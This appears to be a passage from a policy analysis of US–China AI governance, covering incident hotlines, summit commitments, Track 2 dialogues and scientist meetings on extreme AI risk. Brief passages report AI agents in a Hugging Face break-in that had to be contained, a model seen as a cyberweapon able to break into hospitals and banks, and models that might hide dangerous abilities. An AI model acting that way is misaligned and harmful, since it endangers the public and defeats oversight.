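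How far mutual adjustment can go without a court also depends on who gains. Communities around Los Angeles readily agreed to help one another with major fires, since one could strike any of them. Cooperating on pollution was much harder, because a town that policed its factories put them at a disadvantage against factories elsewhere, and each town could excuse its own inaction by pointing to its neighbours.

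Warnings about AI incidents resemble the agreements on fires, because either country could suffer an accident or mistake one for an attack. Limits on AI development look more like pollution control. The risks may be uneven even for warnings. If American companies run the most powerful agents, Washington may expect to send more warnings than it receives, and so reveal more about its systems.

The claim that a polycentric system can survive the failure of one centre applies least well to rival states. California law gave cities considerable protection against interference in their own affairs, but neither American nor Chinese institutions have comparable protection when they deal with a foreign rival. The US government can restrict American institutions' contacts through export controls, visa refusals and conditions on research money, although a company or university can challenge an order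 in court or lobby Congress. Chinese institutions are much less able to refuse their government, and their participants tend to be closer to the state. *The Digital Gorilla* allows for this difference by including state-capitalist systems, in which companies act as extensions of the state.

A channel's independence depends on its less independent side. If an American laboratory can talk to anyone but its Chinese counterpart needs a ministry's permission for every meeting, the ministry can close the channel. Washington can do the same by forbidding a meeting that Beijing would allow. Adding American participants does not help if every Chinese participant needs approval from the same office.

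Still, a government does not always use its power to stop unofficial contact. It has to notice the contact, care about it and accept the consequences of stopping it. Researchers working on a published paper may attract little attention even when relations are bad, whereas engineers discussing an AI system that can attack computer networks would probably attract more. Less sensitive channels are therefore more likely to survive a suspension, but they are seldom the ones that could carry an urgent warning.

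### Forum shopping, blurred responsibility and hidden power

Even where several centres are independent, a government can avoid a subject by choosing among them. Cihon and colleagues describe how states sometimes move an issue to a forum with little power to placate people at home. A government that did not want to discuss its test results could point to a scientific conference as proof that it was already cooperating.

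Moving to another forum can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and obtained a separate treaty banning the mines. But neither the United States nor China has joined it, and a warning system between the two countries cannot work without both.

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which the United States led and China joined, is a closer precedent. It obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, while the main UN talks were deadlocked. Some scholars think it helped climate policy, so a smaller forum may be useful if it keeps reluctant powers involved.

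Having many centres can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. The political scientist Evan Lieberman found this problem in infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape. Several bodies had the same or similar tasks, so citizens did not know whom to blame, and each body had a reason to leave the work to others. One remedy is to give every task a single owner, which is roughly how the American police departments avoided duplication. But giving an incident warning a single owner would also remove the backup. The duty to report can stay shared, as long as one office is answerable for sending the warning.

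Formal independence can also conceal who holds power. Cihon and colleagues observe that a few actors control much of the supply of computing power and machine learning expertise, so they can influence many forums at once. *From Firms to Computation* replies that spreading vetoes across institutions makes capture difficult. That is convincing when an outsider has to win over each institution separately, but much less so when one government already supervises all the institutions on its side.

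Cihon and colleagues also raise the possibility that the real obstacle is geopolitical, in which case a new institutional structure would not address it. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and rearranging the forums would not change their interests. This is a serious objection to the hope that several channels could produce strict limits on AI. It matters less for incident warnings, because rival governments can both want to know whether an attack on a hospital was an accident.

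## Official AI talks between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing have tried to hold official talks on AI since November 2023. Their presidents have repeatedly agreed to talk, but their officials have had much less success carrying out those agreements.

### From Woodside to Lima

The two governments held their first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI at the Woodside summit, which also restored military talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai traces official cooperation on AI to the summit.

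American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were mainly concerned with export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The delegations had come to discuss different subjects, and the meeting achieved little.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for Beijing's lack of interest. One was suspicion, because Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The other was that Chinese companies concentrate on applying AI in industry, so the danger of a very powerful system escaping control seemed remote to Beijing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second explanation. He notes that Chinese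 engineers follow American work closely and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of having too little computing power to keep up. If he is right, Beijing's lack of interest was partly a bargaining position. A delegation with more Chinese engineers might have understood the American concerns better, but it would have been just as suspicious.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, an idea that unofficial dialogues had already explored. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". Neither side gave up much, since neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement covered only the decision, so both militaries could still use AI to detect missiles or analyse intelligence. Even so, only the two governments could make this commitment, because nobody else commands their weapons.

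### A lapse that nobody ordered

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he found its view of AI much more laissez-faire and its officials uninterested. The two governments held no further meetings, although Beijing did not suspend the talks and Washington did not formally end them. An official channel can therefore fail through neglect, which is harder to notice or protest than a suspension because there is no decision to reverse.

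The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Officials and people in the industry saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, the two governments quietly discussed reviving the emergency line. A senior American official said the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

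Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times at the time that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on AI governance. Most saw AI as a race that only one country could win. The revival of talks depended on the White House and on alarm about a single AI model.

After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Beijing's confirmation was vaguer. On 19 May, a foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September, Kimmel still found few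 details of that dialogue.

### What the September texts contain

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before, the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel.

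Both governments then published what the presidents had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the AI passages from both governments, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

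Under both texts, the two governments will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. They also agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The "next exchange" is to take place in November 2026 according to the Chinese version, and by November 2026 according to the American one. The word "next" suggests that the governments counted earlier talks, probably those of the previous weekend, as the first exchange.

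These commitments are modest. A promise to exchange views does not require a government to answer a particular question or change how it tests its models. The incident channel did not yet exist, and neither passage set a date for opening it.

The texts also don't specify who would operate the channel. It could connect foreign ministries, finance ministries, testing institutes or military command posts. The choice matters because, in both capitals, the officials who understand AI testing tend to lack political authority.

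They also do not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. These would lead to very different conversations. After the theft of a model, the victim would use the line to make an accusation. In a market crash, perhaps neither government would know whose system was responsible. The channel seems meant for cases in which one government knows that a system from its own country has caused harm and wants to tell the other first, and only some intrusions fit that description.

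Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. That leaves open how quickly the recipient must reply and whether a government must report an incident the other side has not detected. Leaving the trigger vague would let officials use the line in unforeseen situations, but a government could also hide an embarrassing accident and later claim that it had not counted as an incident.

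### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent was more specific in an interview the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

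According to Bessent, the presidents went further than the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. The broader commitment also raises harder questions, because an interceptor that must fire within seconds may leave a human operator little to do except approve. Bessent did not say which actions count as major or how either side would check compliance.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Before the September summit, Trump had been much less enthusiastic, writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

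None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions a working session of the new dialogue or progress in setting up the incident channel. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised for November. If so, they kept to their schedule but did not settle who would staff the incident channel.

The presidents planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected decisions there on tariff cuts and the two countries' trade truce. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Bessent had said it would be extended by two months. The extension would end less than a month after the summit.

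### What official talks do well

Only governments can require AI companies to report serious incidents or order their armed forces to keep a human in charge of an attack. A president's statements on such matters also carry more authority than those of any scientist or company. Leaders speak to each other fairly often. In May 2026, Wang Yi said in remarks published by China's Foreign Ministry that Trump and Xi had met twice and spoken by phone five times since Trump had returned to office. That is about one contact every ten weeks, which is enough to revive a stalled dialogue. But officials would need a way to arrange an unscheduled call for a warning that must arrive within hours.

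The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite a new dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power that they cannot buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. In Geneva, by contrast, export controls had dominated the talks.

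This is encouraging but weak evidence that the AI dialogue can survive such disputes. Xi was hosting the summit, and the two countries had an unfinished tariff deal, so both leaders would have lost much more than a conversation about AI by cancelling. A separate meeting of AI officials would have been easier to cancel.

The two militaries' working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai during the week of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September, the militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A military line might carry a warning about an AI system if the new incident channel were closed or unfinished, so official contact has a little redundancy of its own. But the Chinese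 military describes its talks as carrying out what the two presidents agreed, so a quarrel between the presidents could close both the military line and the incident channel.

A working hotline does not guarantee that anyone will answer. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call, and he fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need to talk regularly before an emergency. Regular use would at least make an unanswered call more noticeable, and officials who knew each other might find it harder to ignore one.

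### Two presidents and one Treasury secretary

Wang Yi also described the relationship as "anchored by presidential engagement". This reliance on presidents explains why the dialogue revived so quickly in 2026 and why it could disappear again. Biden's dialogue ended when a new president had other priorities, and the current one also depends on summit statements. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections of November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected changing politics in Washington, the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

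The AI talks also depend on the trade talks, because they are part of them. This has advantages, since trade negotiators meet often and Bessent has direct access to the president. But if tariff negotiations broke down, the meetings at which officials are supposed to design the incident channel might stop too, and the governments could lose a safety measure over a trade dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

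Bessent negotiates tariffs, defends chip restrictions and speaks for Washington on AI safety, which may also make his safety proposals harder to believe. When he described the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a proposal from him was meant to prevent accidents or to keep China behind. The administration has also been divided over chips. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China while Bessent was more hawkish, although Bessent later played down their differences.

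Treasury officials would also need help with the technical work, since they do not usually test AI models. The Geneva meeting had already suffered because one delegation was not prepared for a technical discussion. A separate group of specialists, reporting to the same leaders, could keep working when the trade talks stalled, but the published September texts do not provide for one.

### Which subjects might survive

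Kimmel polled two groups of experts on which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, and published the results in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between governments would make meaningful progress, given how often such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

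The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, where the Lima commitment offers a starting point, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open source software. Participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

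When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from nonstate actors, such as terrorist groups
- nuclear risk.

The first three concern dangers from third parties, so neither government has to admit that its own systems or intentions are the problem. They also resemble Bessent's first description of the dialogue in May, which was about keeping models away from nonstate actors. Incident warnings are more awkward because a government may have to report that a company under its jurisdiction has lost control of a system.

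The poll was small, and Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 5, that topic's average would have risen by more than 0.4 points, so small differences in rank mean little. The gap between the groups is more informative because it appeared in nearly all the topics. Both groups may be biased, the former officials because they had seen many dialogues fail, and the others because they were giving their time to dialogues they presumably hoped would succeed. For an official channel, the former officials' pessimism about feasibility probably deserves more weight because they have tried to negotiate with Beijing on behalf of a government, though the safety specialists may be better judges of the dangers.

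### The case against talking, and the reply

American sceptics, in turn, fear that talks could favour Beijing. Kimmel summarises the argument that Beijing gives up little in direct talks and gains from long negotiations because they delay changes it does not want. China may also use claims of weakness to win concessions. American critics say it did so before joining the World Trade Organization and in cyber talks with the Obama administration, and that the resulting agreements disadvantaged American companies. Remler wants Washington to enter AI talks with "clear-eyed expectations" based on its own interests.

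Sceptics also doubt that the two governments mean the same thing by safety. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he might have meant AI that does not harm its users, or AI that is safe from foreign interference and helps China develop its own technology. Critics add that China has enforced earlier cyber and trade commitments slowly and inadequately.

These complaints would all apply to a bargain in which Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. The exchange would be lopsided, because a buyer can use chips for years after delivery, while a promise to test models carefully is hard to check and easy to abandon. Beijing, however, regards the controls as an attempt to hold China back, so it would see little sense in accepting limits on advanced AI while Washington restricted the chips that China needs to catch up. The Chinese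 economist Cui Fan told Global Times that he thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

Washington does not appear to have made such a bargain in 2026. It tightened chip rules in the same week that the presidents discussed AI safety. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none. But he worried that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones. The tariff talks planned for Miami also gave both sides a chance to exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

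Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' points but thinks the two countries still share enough risks to make talks worthwhile. He would leave export controls to the economic channels that already discuss them, and would not expect agreement on censorship. Keeping export controls out of the AI talks is difficult when the same Treasury secretary handles both trade and AI safety. It would be easier if the AI dialogue had a different leader with no power to offer chips.

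Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offers a more limited defence of talks. He told a panel, in remarks reported by VOA, that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear, but that talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Incident warnings suit this approach. They would not require China to slow its AI development or the United States to sell it chips, so neither government's fear of a trap is a strong reason to refuse them.

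The Hugging Face break-in also showed that American and Chinese AI systems are already entangled. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents, according to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing. Engineers could download that model without either government's permission. If the next incident requires help that only the Chinese company's staff can give, American officials will need to know whom to contact.

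## Dialogues among former officials and how their ideas reach governments

Former officials and scholars kept meeting during the lapse in official AI talks in 2025 and early 2026. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, about one every six months. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026, so the pace hardly changed.

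A spare channel should provide at least that continuity. But no participant can commit a government, so a dialogue like this affects policy only through transfer, which is when an idea from unofficial talks becomes part of official policy. Participants often say that transfer happens, but outsiders find it hard to check.

### Who runs the dialogues

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is among the oldest. Chris Meserole explained why he helped start it in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. He feared an arms race in which each country built up its military AI in response to the other, with almost no communication about what either intended.

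The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, both private, have funded the meetings, which usually take place in neutral countries. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American team in the years before the webinar. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels, and mentions a few "important" others who prefer to stay anonymous. The twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, drew nearly 40 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

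The teams published nothing for the first few years. They exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe China doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to rush unsafe systems into service and will be tempted to rush their own. He believes the memos helped counter that argument by showing that the Chinese experts understood the failures.

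Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue in which AI weapons caused accidents. She never revealed which country was which, so participants had to consider that the accident could happen to either. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that their choices showed what each feared most.

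The teams also compiled a glossary. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25. They compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published rather than writing compromise ones. The comparison is useful because the two governments can mean different things by the same term. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains that Beijing counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would cover almost none of the systems a military might want.

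Other dialogues treat AI as one subject among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed chips, AI and mobile networks off the record. They agreed on joint recommendations, which appear in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

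Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that will become public. Officials can read joint recommendations, but participants may leave out whatever they could not defend at home.

The Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 and met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The agenda covered political trust, trade and AI. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), which relies on China's state broadcaster, mentions Chinese government departments among the participants, but on the American side it mentions only organisations such as the Asia Society. If no American officials came, the Americans could speak directly to people in the Chinese government, but the Chinese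 relied on someone in Washington asking the Americans what they had heard.

### From a role-play to the Pentagon

A separate Track 2 series on military AI met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop interviewed two of the American participants beforehand for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked for anonymity. Both had left government before they joined the series.

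The meetings are private. The two Americans spoke to the reporter only on condition that the article not appear until the meeting ended.

The series took up AI in about 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants wanted to start with broad principles, and the Americans used case studies to show that principles weren't enough. In one role-play, a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to hit another's aircraft, killing the pilot. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency before using the weapon.

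The same problem would affect an incident channel for AI. A government could deliver a warning within minutes, but the recipient might not believe it without already knowing something about how that government tests its systems.

From there the group worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and methods of testing. The discussions were sometimes unpleasant. In one about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75% safety would be enough and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

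The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper with 22 recommended practices, which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024. The white paper very probably came from the same series of talks, and it followed nearly two years of Track 2 discussion on the same subject. It recommends that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". Other practices include testing a system in conditions close to those of real use and working out beforehand which catastrophic errors it could make.

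Before the talks in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices, and it expected to review the results with them afterwards. One participant said that former officials could also "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues and hoped that the Chinese did the same, which suggests that the Americans could not be sure what happened to their ideas in Beijing.

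### How an idea leaves the room

Peter Jones, a University of Ottawa scholar who runs Track 2 dialogues, observed in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) that officials tend to distrust ideas from outside the bureaucracy, which can complicate their work or weaken their control of an issue. Organisers therefore invite retired senior officials, who know how a ministry operates and whose former colleagues will at least listen to them. Many of the 70 or so participants in Jones's Ottawa Dialogue, which works on South Asia, once held power and "still have the ears of their successors", according to the University of Ottawa's *Dialogue amidst conflict*.

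Officials usually do not act on an idea as soon as they are briefed on it. Jones observes that Track 2 ideas do best at the rare moments when officials are looking for a new approach. A dialogue held earlier can help bring such a moment about, Jones argues, by showing that alternatives exist and by leaving credible people on both sides who will argue for them. Jones therefore disagrees with some critics, who conclude that a dialogue held too early is wasted effort.

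Former officials can also bring ideas with them when they return to office. Some of the people who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, on both sides, had met earlier in Track 2 talks. Jones thinks those talks probably did not cause the deal, but made the negotiators familiar with one another and each other's concerns. This route may work faster in Washington than in Beijing, because every change of American administration sends some officials to think tanks and brings others back into government.

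In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials hear ideas directly. But participants may start repeating official positions, which Jones says organisers must constantly work to prevent.

A government can also use an unofficial meeting to try out a proposal it isn't ready to make officially. If the other side reacts badly, the government can say the speaker was a private citizen. Governments have similarly used intermediaries just to make contact. John Major, the British prime minister, told Parliament that it would turn his stomach to talk to the leaders of the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. His government had already begun secret discussions with them through intermediaries.

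Jones describes an "Autonomy Dilemma" for organisers of these dialogues. Well-connected participants can get an idea to officials but may think too much like them, while independent participants may have fresher ideas that no official will read. Few people are well connected, so the same ones tend to take part repeatedly.

Researchers have little evidence on how often these dialogues work. In *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, Carson (2012) studied two initiatives on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that had recruited participants close to officials. She found it hard to judge their success because no official negotiations were under way to receive their ideas. She also noted that most of the literature came from people who ran such projects. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a review for donors, Founders Pledge complains that public arguments for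 Track 2 are often "extremely fuzzy" about how building trust changes what states do.

### Did unofficial talks change official policy?

Sarah Beran and Jack Shanahan have each given an example of ideas reaching governments through unofficial dialogues between the United States and China. Beran says the White House used Track 2 meetings to air ideas for restoring military talks after August 2022. She doesn't say that the meetings persuaded Beijing to resume the talks. Her account is unusually good evidence because it comes from the government that used the meetings, while most such accounts come from people who take part in the dialogues. But Beran also has a stake in the dialogues, because by 2026 she was about to become president of the National Committee.

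To test her account, a historian could compare the ideas raised in the Track 2 meetings with the terms the two governments adopted in November 2023, and ask Chinese officials where they first heard those ideas. If American diplomats were making the same suggestions through the embassy, the meetings may have added little. They did not bring quick results, since the military talks stayed suspended for fifteen months.

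Shanahan told KPBS that the 2024 Lima commitment on nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track 2 work on the subject.

The dates are consistent with this. In April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, Brookings reported that its team and Tsinghua's had agreed on the same principle. China first made such a statement at Lima, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), so the presidents were not merely repeating an old Chinese policy.

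But there are other explanations. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France, so the dialogue did not have to persuade Washington. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the China scholar Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, called the idea low-hanging fruit that "even the craziest dictator" could probably accept. Kimmel adds that the two governments had their own working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Chinese officials could therefore have heard the proposal directly from American officials.

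Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons may have been a little harder to reach than Wang thought. In 2023 the State Department removed a passage on the subject from an international declaration on military AI because some governments were not ready to endorse it. A newspaper report that Biden and Xi would pledge at Woodside to keep AI out of nuclear weapons also proved premature. Beijing's position changed over the following year, and the unofficial dialogue may have contributed by letting Chinese experts examine the formula beforehand.

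Chinese records could show that the agreement would have come anyway, for example if the military had adopted the principle for its own reasons, or if Chinese officials had accepted it in the 2024 working group without consulting anyone from the dialogues. Similar promises by other nuclear powers without years of Track 2 work would also count against Shanahan's claim, but a Chinese official who recalled taking the wording from a CISS briefing would support it. On the public evidence, Track 2 probably made the commitment easier, but "only possible" is too strong.

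One participant in the Thailand meeting similarly said that AI would probably not have been among the results of the Woodside summit without Track 2. That claim is harder to accept, because Biden said at the time that almost every major leader he met wanted to talk about AI, and ChatGPT had been in the news for a year.

Looking only at the proposals that governments adopted can also overstate the dialogues' influence. By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. If Bessent described the Shenzhen meeting correctly, the two presidents accepted something close to that in November 2026. This would be weak evidence of a second success for the teams, because people who meet for seven years and discuss most of the important questions about military AI will have anticipated nearly anything the governments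 later agree on. A fairer test would list every proposal from the dialogues, including the 22 testing practices, and count how many the governments adopted.

Such a count would have to include failures like the Geneva meeting. Brookings had expected officials to "pick up the baton" from the unofficial teams, which had already spent more than four years learning where they misunderstood each other. The two government delegations still arrived in Geneva with different agendas. A short principle that both leaders could announce seems to have been easier to pass on to governments than practical knowledge of how to hold a useful meeting.

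### The sceptics' case, and a reply

Sceptics doubt that people outside government can advance these discussions. Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House and now moderates and takes part in the Brookings dialogue, has heard this doubt both in and out of government. He raised it with his colleague David Edelman in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference.

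Edelman, also a former official, agreed that Track 2 participants are not the government and can never claim better access than officials have. He said the participants' job is to explore ideas for overlapping policies, and the governments remain free to disown the results. He said serving officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outside experts to suggest directions they might not have considered.

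That is a good reason to hold the dialogues, but it doesn't show that governments use the ideas that come out of them. The deniability Edelman values also makes this hard to find out, because a government that tries an idea in private because it may want to disown it is unlikely to say later where the idea came from. The lack of official testimony therefore doesn't prove much either way.

Hass tells impatient critics that progress is "jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing and a later one achieving a lot. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, also describes the discussions from 2019 to 2024 as halting. This may well be true, but the same argument could also justify continuing a dialogue for years after it had stopped being useful. Funders could reasonably ask what each dialogue had changed in the previous two or three years.

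Sceptics are right to scorn some meetings. CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021) describes one at which Chinese officials, some with unofficial titles, told a group of influential Canadians what Ottawa had to do to regain Beijing's favour and showed little interest in the Canadians' views. The Canadians learned what Beijing wanted, but the two sides developed no ideas together.

For an idea to reach a government, someone there must also be willing to hear it. Some participants told KPBS in September 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track 2 than its predecessors. Experts can still meet, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did in 2025, but their proposals may go unused. Kyle Chan of Brookings sees a similar difficulty in Beijing. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he says an official dialogue is valuable because it shows that China's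 leaders have given the subject a "green light". Beran hoped to use such a signal by building the National Committee's next meeting around whatever Trump and Xi said at their September summit.

The membership of these dialogues also limits the ideas they can produce. Of the 17 people on Tsinghua's published list, only one heads an engineering laboratory, and most of the others specialise in international relations, security or law. A commentary in China-US Focus argues for a wider range of participants, partly because experts could advise on technical safety measures. Former officials did not need to know how a language model works to agree that humans should control nuclear weapons, but they would need to know this to agree on how to test whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

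## Dialogues among Western and Chinese scientists on extreme AI risk

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers from China and the West to discuss extreme AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse or by escaping human control. Participants met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and signed a joint statement each time.

Two of those meetings took place after the official AI talks between Washington and Beijing had lapsed, one in Shanghai in July 2025 and the other in London in April 2026, a month before Trump went to Beijing. Contact among scientists can therefore continue without official talks. But these meetings don't show whether it would survive government opposition, because neither government is known to have tried to stop them.

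### Founders and hosts

Four people started the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and separated from it in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

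Participants' own institutions have often hosted the meetings. Russell's centre at Berkeley was a partner in the first, and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in the fourth. The Berggruen Institute hosted the third at its house in Venice. It has also funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so the two channels share a backer.

The scientists usually agree on a statement and then present it to people with more power. In Beijing in March 2024, they presented one to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is not a commitment. Policymakers joined the Venice meeting, and the Shanghai group again met Chinese officials. The published accounts of these sessions mention no serving American officials, so the dialogues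 seem to have reached the Chinese government more directly than the American one.

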